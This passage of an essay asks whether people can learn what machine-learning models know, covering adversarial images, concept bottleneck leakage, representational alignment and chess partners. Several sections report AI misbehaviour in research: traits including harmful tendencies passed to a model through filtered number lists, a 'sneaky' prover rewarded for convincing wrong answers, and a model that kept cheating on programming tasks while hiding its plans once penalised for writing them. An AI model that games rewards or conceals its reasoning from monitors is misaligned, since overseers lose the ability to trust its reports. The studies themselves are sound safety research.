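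Not every adversarial image contains something to learn. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some exploit blind spots in a single network without using any predictive feature. According to *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), robust features usually have recognisable edges and colours, whereas non-robust ones resemble meaningless noise. But *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some of this noise is entangled with meaningful features, so it may be less alien than it looks. For instance, a faint speckle might help a network detect fur. Other patterns are accidents of the image collection, and someone who learned those would learn nothing about animals.

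*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* gives two possible reasons why people don't recognise the useful patterns. Human eyesight may not be sharp enough, or people may be unable to grasp fine patterns spread over a whole picture. Limited eyesight would be a display limit, which stronger contrast might overcome, while an inability to grasp such patterns could be a learnability limit.

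### Guessing what the network saw

Adversarial images are easier for people to decipher than their reputation suggests. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked people to guess which label a machine had given to each picture. Many of the pictures were abstract patterns that a network had confidently classified as objects, such as a golden blob labelled "bagel". The table shows how many participants and how many pictures scored above chance.

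| Task | Participants above chance | Pictures above chance |
|---|---|---|
| Choose between the network's label and a random one | 98% | 94% |
| Choose between the network's first and second choices | 91% | 71% |
| Choose from all 48 labels | 88% | 79% |
| Match a label to one of eight pictures that look like television static | 81% | 100% |
| Guess how a network misread an altered handwritten digit | 89% | 73% |

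People can beat chance and still get many answers wrong. In the first task, they chose the network's label 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some pictures also contained visible clues. One labelled "baseball" had red cross-hatched lines that looked like stitching.

*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* disputes the result. It reports that agreement between people and networks was weak and varied greatly between participants and pictures. It also reports that people seemed to make educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. For example, a yellow blob is easy to match if only one of the available labels names a yellow object. When the researchers controlled for the choice of pictures and labels, agreement fell almost to chance.

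We can't learn much from either set of experiments about the subtle alterations that Ilyas and colleagues studied. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) tested those more directly in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. They showed people two nearly identical versions of a photograph, of an omelette for example, and asked which looked more like a cat. One version was altered to make networks more likely to classify it as a cat. People could look for as long as they liked.

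People were slightly more likely than chance to choose the version that the networks favoured, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 levels out of 255. In one experiment, each version was altered towards a different object. People's choices changed with the question, so they weren't just picking the more distorted picture. With the smallest alterations, they picked the expected version in 52% of trials, compared with 85.3% for a network that wasn't used to make the alterations. People's advantage over guessing was therefore about 6% of the network's. Larger alterations had more effect.

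The researchers suggest that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistical patterns in natural images. If so, part of the distinction is visible to people, but too faint to affect what they normally report seeing.

None of these participants received training, so the results can't show what people could learn. A teacher could make the alterations ten times stronger, have people guess, tell them the right answer after each picture, and then gradually reduce the strength. If people failed even with the strongest alterations, eyesight alone could not explain the failure. If they succeeded only with strong ones, the main limit would be how the alterations were displayed. A control group could study equally strong patterns with random labels.

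### A fondness for owls, passed on in numbers

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described a stranger case, called **subliminal learning**. They instructed a language model to love owls, had it continue lists of numbers, and discarded any answer that contained anything but numbers. They then trained a second copy of the original model on about 10,000 of these lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy chose owls about 12% of the time before the training and about 60% afterwards.

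The same method passed on harmful tendencies. The researchers trained a model that gave dangerous advice, collected its lists of numbers and removed any list containing numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. A model trained on the remaining lists still gave harmful answers more often.

The effect generally disappeared when the two models had different origins. Numbers from a small OpenAI model did not pass on its preferences to Alibaba's Qwen model. This suggests the lists don't contain a hidden message that any clever reader could decode.

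A toy model shows what could happen instead. Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, which both start at 1. It outputs a + b, and b is the strength of its preference for owls. The researchers raise b to 2 in the teacher, which now outputs 3. The student still has the original weights and outputs 2. Training the student to output 3 raises both weights equally, to 1.5, because both affect the output equally. The student's preference for owls has therefore risen from 1 to 1.5, although it was trained only on the number 3.

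In a model from another family, fondness for owls might depend on a third weight that has no effect on numbers. Learning to output 3 would then leave that fondness unchanged. Cloud and colleagues proved more generally that when a student and teacher have the same starting weights, a small enough step towards imitating the teacher's output on any subject can't move the student's weights in the opposite direction from the teacher's.

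A person who reads the lists is in the same position as the unrelated model. The main obstacle is that the numbers, like the encrypted message, don't present the trait in a form she can use, so the case is closest to a display limit. Intake is a smaller obstacle. If each of the 10,000 lists contains ten three-digit numbers, together they hold about a million bits, which she could read in 28 hours at 10 bits a second. If she also had the model's weights, she could in principle work out what the lists would do to it, but the calculation would take far longer than anyone would tolerate. Cloud and colleagues found that even the same model did not detect the trait when it only read the lists in a prompt.

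The trait is easy to understand, and anyone can discover it by asking the model about its favourite animal. Subliminal learning shows that data can influence a machine in ways that a human reader won't notice, but it isn't an example of a concept that people can't learn.

### Has anyone learned from AlphaFold?

Brinkmann and colleagues class AlphaFold as an example of a machine discovery that people can't learn or preserve. It's plausible that AlphaFold has given people no new intuitions so far, since biologists mostly use it to get predictions, but that doesn't show that people couldn't develop them. Brinkmann and colleagues report no attempt to teach people what AlphaFold has learned.

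AlphaFold starts from the sequence of a protein's building blocks and relies partly on an idea biologists already had. If two positions in a protein touch, a change at one often requires a matching change at the other. Researchers can therefore compare related proteins from many species to look for positions that change together. AlphaFold uses such comparisons, along with much else it learned from known structures.

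A person can understand this idea in a minute but would struggle to apply it. Suppose a protein has 300 positions and a biologist has the sequences of 1,000 related proteins. Each position holds one of 20 common building blocks, or up to 4.3 bits, so the whole table holds up to 1.3 million bits. Reading it at 10 bits a second would take about 36 hours, although similarities between the sequences would reduce this. Comparing all 44,850 pairs of positions at a minute each would then take a month without sleep, and she would still have to work out a shape that fits all the results. The limits we can identify here are the time needed to take in the data and to carry out the procedure.

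People can also develop some intuition for protein shapes. In the online game Foldit, players with little training in biology fold proteins on a screen and receive a score. In 2011 they produced a model of a virus enzyme that helped scientists determine its structure after other methods had failed for years. The game's tools did much of the calculation, so this was aided access, and AlphaFold is far more accurate across proteins in general. But the players' success is evidence against the idea that protein folding is closed to human learners. Researchers could find out more by giving players AlphaFold's predictions as feedback during practice, then testing them on unfamiliar proteins without that feedback.

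## Can the machine's representation be changed to suit the learner?

Engineers can change a machine to suit the learner, whereas Foldit players have to take proteins as they are. They can train a model to use concepts people already have, or to produce answers people can follow. Such changes may make the model easier to learn from, but they may also remove the unfamiliar distinctions that made it worth studying. It therefore matters what the model lost with each change, as well as what people gained.

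### Forcing predictions through named concepts

A **concept bottleneck model**, a design that Pang Wei Koh and colleagues named in 2020, makes predictions in two steps. For example, one network scores a photograph of a bird on a fixed list of concepts, such as "yellow breast" and "hooked beak". A second network then predicts the species only from those scores. A birdwatcher can read the scores, correct one that is wrong, and see whether the prediction changes.

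*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) lists three ways to train the two networks. In independent training, the second network learns from the true concept labels. In sequential training, it learns from the first network's predictions after the first has been trained. In joint training, both networks learn together, so the first network's scores can change to improve the second's predictions.

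The bottleneck usually reduces accuracy. On photographs of 200 bird species, Koh and colleagues' ordinary network got about 17.5% wrong, while the bottleneck versions got about 20% wrong with joint training and 24% with independent training.

Joint training may appear to sacrifice little accuracy partly because of **leakage**, where the scores contain information unrelated to the concepts' names. Suppose two bird species have yellow breasts. If the first network gives one species 0.91 for "yellow breast" and the other 0.97, the second network can distinguish them by whether the score is above 0.94. A reader who sees "yellow breast" for both birds can't tell why the predictions differ. In a stranger example from *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), a model that had to predict whether a person was male encoded the name of a basketball team in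 its score for "young".

Rounding every score to yes or no would remove the code in the bird example. But *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) notes that leakage also occurs with yes-or-no concepts, though more weakly. The first network could still output "no" for some yellow-breasted birds as a signal to the second network.

Leakage doesn't lower accuracy, so it is easy to miss. One way to find it is to predict the species once from the true concept labels and once from the network's concept scores. If the scores give more accurate predictions than the true labels, they must contain extra information. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) measures how much extra information the scores contain about the final label and, separately, about one another. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied such measures, where zero means no leakage, to four designs,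 with one training run each.

| Design | Extra information about the label | Extra information about other concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Each concept as a list of numbers | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic concepts | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based | 0.002 | 0.000 |

The energy-based design looks best, but it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts. Its concepts are therefore unlikely to leak, but they may also explain little about its predictions.

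Engineers introduced the lists of numbers to recover lost accuracy. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) objects that the choice of concepts sets the basic limit on accuracy. If two species match on every chosen concept, a model can separate them only if other information leaks through. A strict bottleneck therefore limits a model to distinctions that people have already named. The leaked information may be the most interesting part for a learner. Researchers could collect birds whose true concepts match but whose scores differ, and look for what separates them.

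### How much detail should a representation keep?

Peng, Tucker and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Guided Complexity-Controlled Abstractions*, let a network form its own concepts and controlled roughly how many bits it used for them. The network encoded each picture as one of a limited set of learned vectors, called prototypes, and needed fewer bits when it used fewer prototypes. The researchers gradually raised a penalty that pushed the network towards fewer prototypes, and saved copies of the network along the way.

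The network first learned to recognise ten kinds of clothing. It then had to sort the same pictures into tops, shoes and everything else, with just one labelled example per group. Accuracy peaked at about 70%, at an intermediate level of detail. With too many prototypes, the system can learn little about boots from one labelled sandal, and with too few, different groups merge. At a low setting, T-shirts, pullovers, coats, shirts and dresses all shared a prototype, so no later training on those codes could separate the dresses, which belonged with "everything else", from the tops.

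Simplifying helped mainly when examples were scarce. With 50 labelled examples per group, the most detailed versions did almost as well as the best. With enough data, a method that used continuous codes did better than the prototypes.

Peng and colleagues also asked 80 people to choose which of four saved versions suited the new task. Among those who saw pictures of the prototypes, 55% chose the best version, compared with 10% of those who saw a graph of how accurately each version could rebuild its input. Guessing would give 25%. People who saw the graph did worse than chance because it drew them towards the version with the smallest rebuilding error, which kept too much detail. But people who saw prototypes from a competing design did no better than chance, so pictures of a model's concepts don't always help. These percentages are rough because each group had only 20 people. The task was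 also to choose a level of detail for a machine, which people may be able to do without learning the machine's distinctions.

If language models already discard detail that people need, further compression would be the wrong change. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, argue that they do. Their measure of how well a set of groups C represents a set of items X is

I(X; C) + β × (average squared distance from the group's centre).

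The first term counts bits and the second measures error, as in Imel and Zaslavsky's model of human learners. Lower totals are better. Shani and colleagues set β to 1.

Suppose a model places four animals along a line, with the robin at 0, the sparrow at 1, the bat at 2 and the mouse at 5. People group the bat with the mouse because both are mammals. These two groups of two keep 1 bit, and the average squared distance from each animal to its group's mean is 1.25, for a total of 2.25. Grouping the bat with the birds instead keeps 0.81 bits and reduces the average squared distance to 0.5, for a total of 1.31. A lower total is better, so grouping the bat with the mouse is worse by this measure.

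Shani and colleagues compared more than 40 models with human judgements about 1,049 items in 34 categories, taken from 1970s psychology experiments. The models' groups broadly matched the human categories, with an agreement of about 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the models barely captured differences in how typical people find the items in a category, such as a robin being a more typical bird than a penguin. For most models, the correlation with human typicality ratings was below 0.2. On the combined measure, the models' groups always scored better than the human categories. Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress aggressively, while people keep "inefficient" detail that helps them reason flexibly.

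The comparison on the combined measure favours the models because the researchers formed the models' groups with k-means, which searches for groups with small squared distances, here measured in the model's own space. Human categories would tend to look inefficient in that space even if they were perfectly efficient in one built from human judgements. The weak match on typicality doesn't depend on k-means, so it is better evidence that models lose detail that people keep.

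The scores on the combined measure did not correlate with the models' results on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Making a model's representation less compact might therefore do little harm to its performance, but the researchers compared existing models and didn't test this by changing one.

### Matching the learner's sense of similarity

In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024), Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues changed vision models to represent images more as people do. They first trained a model to imitate people's choices of the odd one out among three pictures. They then used it to produce many more such choices and adjusted existing vision models to fit them. The adjusted models agreed better with people about both fine differences and broad categories, and also did better on a range of ordinary image tasks.

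That result is encouraging for getting machines and people to share concepts. It is less relevant to concepts that people lack, because a model can learn from human judgements only the similarities that people already notice. The study also measured the models' performance, not what people could learn from them.

*Representational Alignment Supports Effective Teaching* (Sucholutsky, Collins and colleagues, 2024) tested whether sharing a teacher's sense of similarity helps a pupil. Each of 480 participants saw a grid of either 36 blank squares or 49 stick-figure dinosaurs. Every item belonged to a hidden category. A teaching program revealed one label per category, and the participant had to label the rest.

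The program chose an item near the centre of each category on its own copy of the grid, on the assumption that the pupil would give each item the label of its nearest labelled neighbour. The researchers shuffled this copy by different amounts, so an item at the centre of a category on the program's grid could be at the edge on the pupil's, where it was a poor guide to the other members. The labels were always correct, but people generally scored lower the more the two grids differed.

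Higher alignment could even make up for a teacher's mistakes. A teacher that was wrong 40% of the time but had an alignment of 0.8 led to about the same accuracy as a perfect teacher with an alignment of 0.3. However, no participant was taught by a mistaken teacher, because the researchers simulated the errors afterwards by changing the answer key. A teacher that was really mistaken would also choose different examples, and pupils who noticed its mistakes might stop trusting it.

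The link was less clear when each category was a column of the grid. With blank squares, the correlation was 0.59 and could have been due to chance. Many people seemed not to expect columns, and some filled the grid with tile-like patterns. As with the parity rule, the examples were of limited use to learners who weren't considering the right kind of rule.

A representation that suits one learner may not suit another. In simulations, a teacher that tailored its examples to its pupils did very well with one pupil, but its advantage fell quickly as the class grew. The researchers also simulated a school with many kinds of pupils. Pupils scored 38% on average when teachers were assigned by both accuracy and similarity to the pupil, 37% when everyone got the most accurate teacher, and 33% when teachers were assigned at random. The best possible assignment reached 43%.

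### Moves and solutions that a weaker partner can use

Engineers can also change a model's output without changing its internal representation. Strong chess programs often recommend moves that people can't follow up. In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) built programs whose moves leave a weaker partner in a position it can handle.

In one of their games, each side is a team of a strong program and a weak one, and a coin toss before every move decides which of them plays. The weak player was Maia, a program trained to imitate human players, at a level above only about a fifth of players on a popular chess site. The standard strong player was a small version of Leela, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero.

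One new program looked two turns ahead and averaged over who might be playing. Its team scored 66.5% against a team led by Leela, counting a draw as half a win. In ordinary chess, without partners, the same program scored 14% against Leela. Another program searched ahead using only Maia's judgement. It scored about 60% in a variant where the strong player names the type of piece and the weak player chooses the move, but 0.5% in ordinary chess. Maia was a poor replacement for the new programs, so weakness alone didn't explain these results.

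The researchers measured how much each move reduced a team's chance of winning, in percentage points:

| Average loss per move | Team led by Leela | Team led by the look-ahead program |
|---|---|---|
| Strong player | 1.16 | 1.37 |
| Weak player | 4.21 | 3.37 |

The look-ahead program gave up 0.21 points on its own moves, but its partner did 0.84 points better than Leela's partner. Part of that difference came from setting problems for the other team's weak player, which would not help a pupil. The partners were also programs that learned nothing during the games. The experiment shows that a strong player can choose moves that a weaker one can build on, but it does not show that people would learn more from studying those moves.

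Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) did include people in their study, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They first trained a language model on school maths problems, rewarding it only for correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but its written solutions became harder to check. OpenAI, where the researchers worked, reported that people with limited time made nearly twice as many mistakes judging these solutions as judging less optimised ones.

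The researchers then added a smaller model, the verifier, which learned to predict whether a solution was correct. The larger model, the prover, played one of two roles:

- **Helpful:** it earned reward for correct solutions that the verifier found convincing.
- **Sneaky:** it earned reward for wrong solutions that the verifier found convincing.

After each round, the verifier trained on solutions from earlier rounds, which made it harder to fool. A good verifier has to accept the helpful prover's correct solutions and reject the sneaky prover's false ones.

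People took no part in this training, but as it went on they got better at judging the helpful prover's solutions and worse at judging the sneaky prover's, which contained increasingly subtle mistakes. The helpful prover solved more problems than the model did at the start, but fewer than the version rewarded only for correctness, a gap Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". The gap narrowed in later rounds.

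The method requires problems with known answers, and a person can check a solution without learning how to find one. Kirchner and colleagues also distinguish a checkable solution from an explanation of how the model reached it. Later work showed that what a model writes can leave out things that affected the result, as with leaky concept scores. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model for writing about plans to cheat on programming tasks. With enough of this training, the model kept cheating but stopped writing about its plans.

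### What does a readable version lose?

A grandmaster who studies AlphaZero wants ideas that other grandmasters don't have. A model limited to named concepts can't supply them, and a chess program that avoids moves its partner can't follow may avoid the ones she hoped to learn. The drop in performance roughly shows how much a readable model has lost. But a small drop is reassuring only if no unnamed information leaks into the model's predictions, because a leaky model can perform well even when its readable part leaves out important distinctions.

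One approach is to keep the original model and train a simpler one to copy it. In 2017 Nicholas Frosst and Geoffrey Hinton did this for handwritten digits, using a decision tree, which reaches an answer through a short series of branching questions. The tree got about 94.5% right when trained on the true labels alone, and about 96.8% when also trained on a neural network's predictions. The network itself got 99.2%, so training on its predictions closed about half of the gap.

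Each question in this tree was a weighted sum of pixels, so people could follow the path to an answer more easily than they could say what the questions meant. A copy can also match the original's answers while using different distinctions. The weaker version of AlphaZero used to filter chess concepts was also a student model, and it was no more readable than its teacher.

Another reply is to describe the same model in different terms. Suppose one neuron stores the sum of two numbers, an animal's size and its colour, and another stores size minus colour. A large, pale animal with size 3 and colour 1 gives (4, 2), and neither neuron has a simple meaning. Half the sum of these values is the size, 3, and half their difference is the colour, 1. Adding and subtracting size and colour gives back the original values, so the new description loses no information.

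Gauderis and colleagues develop a general theory of such rewriting. They require the explanation of each part to be detailed enough to reproduce what that part does, within a chosen tolerance. If the tolerance is zero, the rewritten model gives the same answers as the original, without losing accuracy. This answers the objection in principle, but their argument is mathematical, and finding a helpful rewriting of a large model is much harder than untangling two neurons.

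An exact rewriting may also be too long to read. A larger tolerance allows a shorter explanation, but it may erase small differences that separate two species, such as 0.91 versus 0.97 for "yellow breast". This is a smaller problem for someone learning a single distinction, because she needs an exact account of only the parts that produce it.

A simplified model can be useful for the first lessons even if it has lost the distinction the learner wants to learn. Once she can predict the simplified model's answers, her teacher can show her the cases where it is wrong and the original model is right. Those cases are the best place to look for what the simplification left out.
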